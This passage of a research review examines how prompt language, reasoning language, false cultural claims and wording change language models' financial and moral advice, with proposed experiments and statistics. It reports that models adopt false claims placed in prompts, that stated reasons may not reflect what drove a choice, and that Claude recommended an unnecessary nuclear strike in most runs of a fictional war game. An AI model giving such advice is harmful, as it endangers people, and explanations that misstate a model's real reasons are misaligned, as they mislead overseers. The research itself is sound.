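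The models even copied loss aversion from research that described it as a bias. GPT-4o's loss-aversion figure was 1.79 after it read the summary of a paper reporting strong loss aversion, and 1.09 when it read nothing. At 1.79, it would accept an even chance of winning $6 only if the possible loss was below about $3.35, compared with about $5.50 at 1.09. This result is weaker evidence of a failure to understand than the fictional experiment, because the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, an instruction the fictional experiment didn't include.

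In a version where people actually preferred one currency, 37.5% of runs copied that preference when it cost nothing, and 17% did so when it halved the expected payoff. A model might therefore be more likely to follow a custom for a small gift than for an expensive one.

### Blocking a cultural norm inside the model

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) introduced CultureLens, which tests what models do with claims about a culture. It covers 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries, all involving customs rather than financial choices. All the prompts are in English. In one situation, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, which by custom the host should open later.

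When the prompt named only the country, advice from Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 27B fitted the local custom in 58% to 75% of cases. When the prompt also falsely said that the custom was the opposite of what it is, the share fell to between 16% and 43%. The models usually repeated the false claim as a fact.

Arif and colleagues then left the false claim in the prompt but prevented Llama and Gemma from drawing on it when they answered. They did this by blocking attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier words as it processes later ones. Qwen's design does not allow this, so they overwrote its internal states for the claim's words instead. The table covers cases in which the model had given the right advice when given only the country.

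| Model | Right advice with the false claim | Right advice with the claim blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 53.3% | 93.4% |

The models still knew the custom, but the false claim was overriding that knowledge. The experiment also largely avoids the problem of disturbing the model. Blocking the country's name or an equally long piece of the situation did not improve the advice. Across all the cases tested, blocking the claim brought Llama and Gemma back to within two percentage points of their results on prompts without it.

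So a cultural idea in the prompt can drive a model's answer. The closest financial parallel is the internal analysis of Islamic-finance answers, which removed the effect of a user's cue. In both experiments, though, the idea came from the prompt. A model that mentions the idea of face unprompted might still be justifying a choice it made for other reasons.

One result from CultureLens fits that possibility. Arif and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state just before its first word, whether the advice would resist the false claim. Given one case where the advice resisted the claim and one where it didn't, the classifier identified the resisting one 79% of the time for Llama, 84% for Gemma and 92% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. The outcome could therefore often be predicted before the model had written any explanation. This may be different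 for a model that reasons at length before it answers, since it has more opportunity to change the outcome.

The supposed source of a claim strongly affected the advice. Only 5% to 7.5% of the advice was right when the prompt attributed the false claim to a guide to local customs, compared with 43% to 91% when the user expressed doubt about the claim. Naming the country along with the claim made Llama and Gemma more likely to follow the claim, even though the country's name gave them the information they needed to reject it.

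### Separating prompt language from reasoning language

Researchers can also change a model's reasons by changing the language it writes them in. A model that gets a question in Chinese often reasons in Chinese too, so simply comparing Chinese and English questions cannot separate the effect of the question's language from that of the reasoning's language. Testing all four combinations, including English questions with Chinese reasoning and Chinese questions with English reasoning, can separate them. The two experiments described here used this design for moral and military decisions, but no published study appears to have used it for financial ones.

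In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), Li, Kang and De Bie gave nine models 1,895 moral dilemmas from Reddit and a Chinese collection. In one dilemma involving money, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of people a model judged in the wrong by 7.2 percentage points on average, while changing the prompt language shifted it by 3.5 points. The results for the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same.

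Changing the prompt language reversed roughly as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, and considerably more for some models. But the reversals from prompt language went in both directions and partly cancelled out, while changes in reasoning language more consistently pushed verdicts in one direction. Reasoning language's net effect could therefore be twice as large without its having twice the effect on each decision.

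The instruction may also have changed more than the language. It told the model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", so it was partly a role-play prompt. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) found that, for relationship advice, playing a speaker of a language is not equivalent to writing in it. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English, and some models kept reasoning in Chinese after being told to use English.

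*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used the same design with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a fictional war game. The model advised a country that was certain to win without a nuclear strike but could launch one. The table shows how often the model recommended the strike in 30 runs per combination.

| Prompt language | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
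|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Reasoning language had the larger effect here as well. But the model recommended the strike only 40% of the time when the prompt was in English and gave no instruction about reasoning. Telling it to reason in English, which it would probably have done anyway, raised this to 93%. An instruction to leave face out of its reasoning could distort a financial choice just as badly.

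Touchent's results without that instruction also show a real pattern like the one in the invented wedding-gift numbers. In English, the model recommended the strike in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. As with face, this difference does not show whether the moral language caused the restraint, and Touchent does not claim that it did.

### A test with proverbs

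A simpler experiment would add a proverb about saving to a financial question and record the model's choice, but no published study appears to have done this. Existing tests such as *BRoverbs* measure whether models know proverbs. Another, *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026), offers four false endings for an Italian proverb and the option to reject them all. A model could do well on both tests even if proverbs never affected its advice.

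In an experiment, researchers could ask a model whether a user should take 1,000 yuan now or a larger amount in a year, and add one line to the question.

| Version | Added line |
|---|---|
| No addition | None |
| Saving proverb | A thin stream flows long. |
| Paraphrase of the saving proverb | Money lasts longer if you spend it slowly. |
| Opposite proverb | If there is wine today, get drunk today. |
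| Paraphrase of the opposite proverb | Enjoy your money while you have it. |
| Unrelated proverb | A frog in a well does not know the sea. |

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model recommends waiting 40% of the time with no added line and 55% with the saving proverb. If the paraphrase also gives 55%, the model is responding to the advice rather than its traditional form. If the paraphrase gives 45%, the advice accounts for 5 points of the increase and the proverb's form for the other 10. If the opposite and unrelated proverbs also give 55%, the content hardly matters, and perhaps any proverb leads the model to imitate a cautious elder in both its wording and its choices.

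A single proverb may have unusual associations, so the experiment would need many pairs. The English pairs could come from the proverbs that Lejarraga and his colleagues rated, but a test in Chinese would need its own set.

The experiment should also vary where the proverb comes from. If the user calls it a personal motto, it is evidence of what the user wants, and a good adviser should take it into account. If it is printed on a calendar that the prompt describes as irrelevant, it should not affect the advice. The CultureLens results suggest that a model might follow the same proverb more readily if the prompt attributes it to an authority.

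The experiment could then test whether the model's stated reasons reflect what influenced its choice by recording whether each reply mentions the proverb. If the proverb changes the choice as often in replies that never mention it as in those that do, the stated reasons are a poor record of what influenced the model.

A proverb may have little effect on some newer models when the question is a bare gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues added 31 sentences, one at a time, to a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 stopped gambling at nearly the same sure amount whichever sentence was added. For Claude Opus 5, that amount varied by about 0.9 tokens, even without the most variable fifth of the results.

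In stories where a model had departed from expected value, Mikaelson and colleagues found that its choices were stable if the prompt spelled out a serious consequence, such as the seizure of a bank. The choices were much easier to shift if the model had to judge for itself how bad the outcome was. A proverb might therefore have more influence on a realistic question than on a lottery. A question about a wedding gift, for example, rarely specifies how serious a loss of face would be.

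## How should cultural differences between models be measured?

Two research groups tested whether models answer more like Chinese people when asked in Chinese, and reached opposite conclusions. Their tests were mostly about social attitudes rather than money, but the disagreement shows what a study of financial choices has to get right.

### A dispute over English and Chinese

*Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) compared English and Chinese answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5. It looked for two differences that psychologists have reported between Chinese and American people. One is whether people put the group first (interdependent) or their own goals first (independent). The other is whether they explain events by their context (holistic) or focus on the people or objects involved (analytic).

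The researchers used seven tasks and collected 100 answers per language for each measure. One task asked how far the model agreed with statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group". Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes another that asked how likely two fighting kindergarteners were to become lovers as adults. A high estimate counted as holistic because it suggests a belief that circumstances change. Both models gave more interdependent and more holistic answers in Chinese. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that the differences were medium to large by the standards of behavioral science.

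MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) also describes a test in which GPT chose an advertising slogan for an insurance company. GPT was more likely to recommend "Your family's future, your promise" over "Your future, your peace of mind" when the request was in Chinese. This is the closest the study came to a financial decision, but it doesn't necessarily show a change in values. An insurer who writes in Chinese probably sells to Chinese speakers, so GPT may have chosen the slogan to suit those customers.

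Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, objected that Lu and colleagues had tested too few models (two) on too few items (4 to 12 per task) to support general conclusions. They wrote 30 to 60 new items per task, because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, and tested four American and four Chinese models, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5. The table shows how much higher the scores were in Chinese than in English, averaged over the models.

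| Task | Scale | Chinese minus English | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting situations to improve | 0 to 1 | +0.005 | DeepSeek and Qwen higher in Chinese |
| Explaining people's behavior | 1 to 7 | +0.02 | Qwen higher, GPT and ERNIE lower |
| Judging logical arguments | Yes or no | 0.00 | None |
| Predicting relationships | 1 to 7 | −0.004 | GPT higher, Kimi lower |

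The averages are close to zero partly because models moved in opposite directions. When explaining behavior, Qwen scored 0.57 points higher in Chinese, while GPT scored 0.18 lower. Of about 30 comparisons between a model's answers in the two languages, seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would usually produce one or two, so language did affect some models.

Sun and Wang's tests also differ from the original ones in ways that could hide an effect. They intended their first task to replace three measures of loyalty to the group, but their sample question, about how likely two people in conflict are to get along better in future, measures belief in change. In their second task, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, although Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones. Their sample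 prompt also included instructions not to assume anything about cultural background and to give a neutral rating when a scenario lacked detail.

Lu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Sun and Wang report that *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original study, decided that their critique did not sufficiently challenge the study's conclusions. Zhang and Lu told Dolan that they advised caution about applying their results to other models or versions. They added that models do not have culture as people do, and probably reproduce patterns in their training text.

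Lu and colleagues showed that two older models answered a small set of questions differently in the two languages, and that the differences matched those between people. Sun and Wang showed that this pattern does not reliably appear in newer models with different questions. Both findings can be true. Testing both generations of models on both sets of questions would show whether the models or the questions explain the different results, but no published study appears to have done this.

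Other studies suggest that language has some effect. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that changing the prompt language can bring a model's opinions closer to those of people in the corresponding country. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, GPT-4o rated how likely it was to recommend a therapist to a friend who seemed depressed, averaging 81 in English and 72 in Chinese. Describing the friend as Chinese rather than American had no significant effect, so the study could separate the effect of language from that of a cultural cue.

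### What a financial comparison needs

A researcher who wants to know whether one model recommends saving more often in Chinese than in English needs to test only that model. To generalize about Chinese and American models, the researcher needs to test several from each country, made by different developers. Each model should answer in both languages, as in Hu and colleagues' crossed design. The questions should cover many decisions, such as saving for an emergency, a wedding or old age.

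Translations need to be checked, often by back-translation, in which a second translator who has not seen the original translates the Chinese version back into English. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* used this check on a test in which seven models rated humans and AI. The models rated humans as more emotionally perceptive than AI in English, but the gap disappeared in Chinese. Back-translation suggested that the Chinese phrase was closer to "considerate", so the difference may have come from the wording. Financial terms can cause the same problem. The English verb "save" covers both putting money aside and spending less, while Chinese normally uses different words for the two.

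Amounts of money are also hard to translate. Suppose a dollar exchanges for 7 units of another currency, and goods in that country cost half as much as in the United States. At the exchange rate, $1,000 becomes 7,000 units, but 3,500 units would buy the same goods. If a model recommends more caution with the 7,000, it may be responding to a sum that is worth more locally. Adjusting for prices or, as in the Global Preference Survey, for household income solves this problem but leaves different numbers in the two versions, so the researcher should also test a version with tokens instead of currency. Questions about delay should state the interest rate and inflation, since 5% interest is attractive when prices are stable but means a loss of purchasing power when they rise by 10% a year.

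Researchers need a human baseline from the same task before they can say that the models' differences resemble those between people. They should report who the people were, when they took part and whether they played for real money. The choice of sample and task can reverse the ranking of two countries, as it did in the conflicting results on Japanese and American patience.

The answers a model is allowed to give can affect the result too. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reexamined an earlier finding about how models value different outcomes. The original test forced the model to choose between two options, and the main findings did not hold when the model could also say it had no preference. A financial test should therefore include an option such as "either is reasonable", and the researcher should report how often models choose it or refuse to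 answer. Leaving out refusals could make two models look similar even though one avoided most of the difficult questions.

Finally, the researcher should score reasons and choices separately. One person can record only the option a model recommends. Another, who is not told the option or the original language, can record whether the explanation mentions face or family duty. If the question has a right answer, the researcher should also score accuracy separately, as in the four-answer test of Islamic finance.

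### Why more runs are not enough

In a hypothetical study with invented numbers, a researcher writes five paraphrases of a savings question in Chinese and five in English, then puts each one to the same model 200 times.

| Language | How often the model recommends saving, by wording | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 55%, 58%, 62%, 66%, 69% | 62% |
| English | 42%, 46%, 50%, 54%, 58% | 50% |

The gap is 12 percentage points. The researcher now wants a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain this estimate is. One approach treats all 1,000 runs per language as independent. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is then

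√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. Multiplying it by 1.96, the usual figure for large samples, gives a margin of about 4 points on either side, so the interval runs from about 8 to 16.

The other approach treats the wordings as the sample, so there are five results per language. Their standard deviations, which measure how much the results vary between wordings, are 5.7 points in Chinese and 6.3 in English. The standard error is

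√(5.7² / 5 + 6.3² / 5) ≈ 3.8 points

With so few results, the multiplier rises to about 2.3, so the margin is almost 9 points and the interval is about 3 to 21.

The first interval is right for a claim about these ten prompts, because it shows how much the gap might change if the researcher ran them again. But a claim about language has to hold for other ways of asking the same question, and rerunning the same wording can't show whether it does. With one wording per language and a million runs, the first method would give an extremely narrow interval even if the whole gap came from one badly chosen word.

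*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives a standard correction for this problem, called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per wording, and ρ measures how much more alike answers to the same wording are than answers to different wordings. In the example, m is 200 and ρ is only about 0.01, but the design effect is still about 3. The 1,000 runs per language therefore contain about as much information as 330 independent runs.

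Real tests have similar problems. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models mention in their answers, estimated a design effect of 3.83 for one comparison between languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular tests. The study by Lu and colleagues raises the same concern about its 100 answers per language, because each task had only a few items.

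Adding wordings narrows the interval more than adding runs does. If the researcher in the example ran the same ten wordings an unlimited number of times, the interval would still be about 5 to 19 points. Spreading 1,000 runs per language over 20 wordings would narrow it to about 7 to 17, assuming the new wordings varied as much as the old ones.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that common formulas for confidence intervals can fail when data points are few or questions are related. Five paraphrases by one researcher may also resemble each other more than real users' questions would.

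The right calculation also depends on how the researcher wrote the questions. In this example, the Chinese and English wordings were written separately. If each Chinese wording were a translation of a particular English one, the researcher should calculate the gap within each pair and analyze those five gaps. That could give a narrower interval, because a phrase that encourages saving might have the same effect in both languages. Comparisons between models have a similar advantage, since every model can answer the same wordings. For a claim about Chinese models in general, though, the sample size is the number of models tested, no matter how many times each one is run.

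### How unstable are models' answers?

Paraphrase noise is the variation in a model's choices when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared it with the differences between 12 models on ten survey questions about values. For each model and question, they calculated

(variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

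A result above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. This happened in 49 of 117 cases. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o mini on only two, so a larger model is not necessarily more consistent.

The ratio describes the noise in a single answer, so a ratio above 1 makes a comparison based on one wording unreliable. Researchers can still compare models by averaging over 30 wordings, which measures each model's position much more precisely. When Nguyen and Ahmad made the instructions friendlier or more combative, Mistral 7B moved by up to 2.4 units on a widely used map of national values, about the distance between some countries, while Qwen2.5 3B moved by only 0.1. But a steady answer can still be a poor measure of culture, since a model might repeat it for reasons unrelated to culture.

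Even the answer format can affect the results. Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 opinion questions and varied the format by reversing the order of the options or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries in their human data.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found similar effects in economic games, including the dictator and ultimatum games. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models. Having the models choose from a list of amounts, instead of naming any amount, made a statistically significant difference to 11 of 20 results. Telling them to play a person of a given gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation made a significant difference in about 36% of cases. These figures do not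 show how large the changes were. GPT-4o gave away exactly half in all 100 runs of the dictator game, so even a small but consistent change would be statistically significant.

The same study found that asking for 25 investment decisions in one prompt, instead of one at a time, made the two small models' choices less consistent with each other but had almost no effect on GPT-4o and DeepSeek. If a researcher compared a small Chinese model with a large American one, the prompt format could create a difference unrelated to culture.

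Models' financial advice also depends on whether a question emphasizes gains or losses. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 240 decisions about money, health, careers and legal rights. They worded each decision two ways, for example giving an investment an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain, and their answers changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Most changes were to or from "uncertain", and the answer switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases.

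To check whether chance could explain these changes, the researchers ran conversational versions of some questions three times on three of the models. Two runs of the same version disagreed 7% of the time, while a run of the gain version and a run of the loss version disagreed 34% of the time. When the prompt stated both probabilities, the disagreement between versions fell to about 7%. A translator who turned "an 80% chance of success" into "a 20% chance of failure" could therefore create a difference between languages, and stating both figures in the prompt would largely remove it.

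A model's general statements about risk don't reliably show what it will choose in a specific case. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles that models endorsed in general questions with the ones they followed in specific cases. On questions about risk, the share of answers that followed a given principle differed between general and specific questions by an average of 47 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these differences may be reasonable. In an example about dating, the general question asked whether people value looks over money, while the specific one asked the model to choose a partner as a fictional person. A model could answer these differently without contradicting itself, just as it could describe Chinese people as thrifty but advise a Chinese user to spend.

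The task a question is part of can affect a model's answer more than the question's wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. When Llama 3.3 70B compared countries, changing the task significantly affected 37% of the results, while paraphrasing affected 10%.

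The models also compared 50 outcomes, such as receiving or owing various sums, saving lives and preventing disasters. Their overall rankings were similar in every context, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio between their values was about 2.5 times as large in one context as in another. This figure compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, so chance accounts for some of it.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of the sums of money changed unusually strongly when it was writing a Reddit post, because it rated debts more favorably. Since owing money is worse than receiving it in any context, Claude may have been choosing what would make a better post. Leaving out the task does not solve the problem, because models given no task reasoned in a formal style similar to a school essay. A comparison between two languages should therefore use the same task in both, and repeat this with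 several tasks.

### What would the results justify saying?

The table assumes that the researcher has checked the translations and that the real payoffs are the same in every version.

| Result | What it would justify saying | What it would not justify saying |
|---|---|---|
| One model recommends saving more often in Chinese, with one wording per language | The model answers these two prompts differently | The language made the difference |
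| The gap holds across many wordings and several tasks | This model's advice depends on the prompt language | Chinese culture is the cause, or other models do the same |
| The gap appears with real currencies but not with tokens | The currency or the size of the numbers affects the choice | The model is thriftier in Chinese |
| Several Chinese models save more than several American ones in both languages | These groups of models differ on this task | National culture explains it better than training data or tuning |
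| The models' differences match those between described samples of people on several tasks | The models reproduce a difference between these samples | A user from either country will want the typical advice |
| Explanations in Chinese mention face more often, but the choices are the same | Language changes the explanation | Concern for face changes the advice |
| Adding a cultural idea changes the choice, while an unrelated line of the same length does not | The idea can influence this model's choice | The model relies on the idea when nobody mentions it |
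| The models show no significant difference, and the interval is wide | The test was too imprecise to rule out a difference | The models are culturally neutral |
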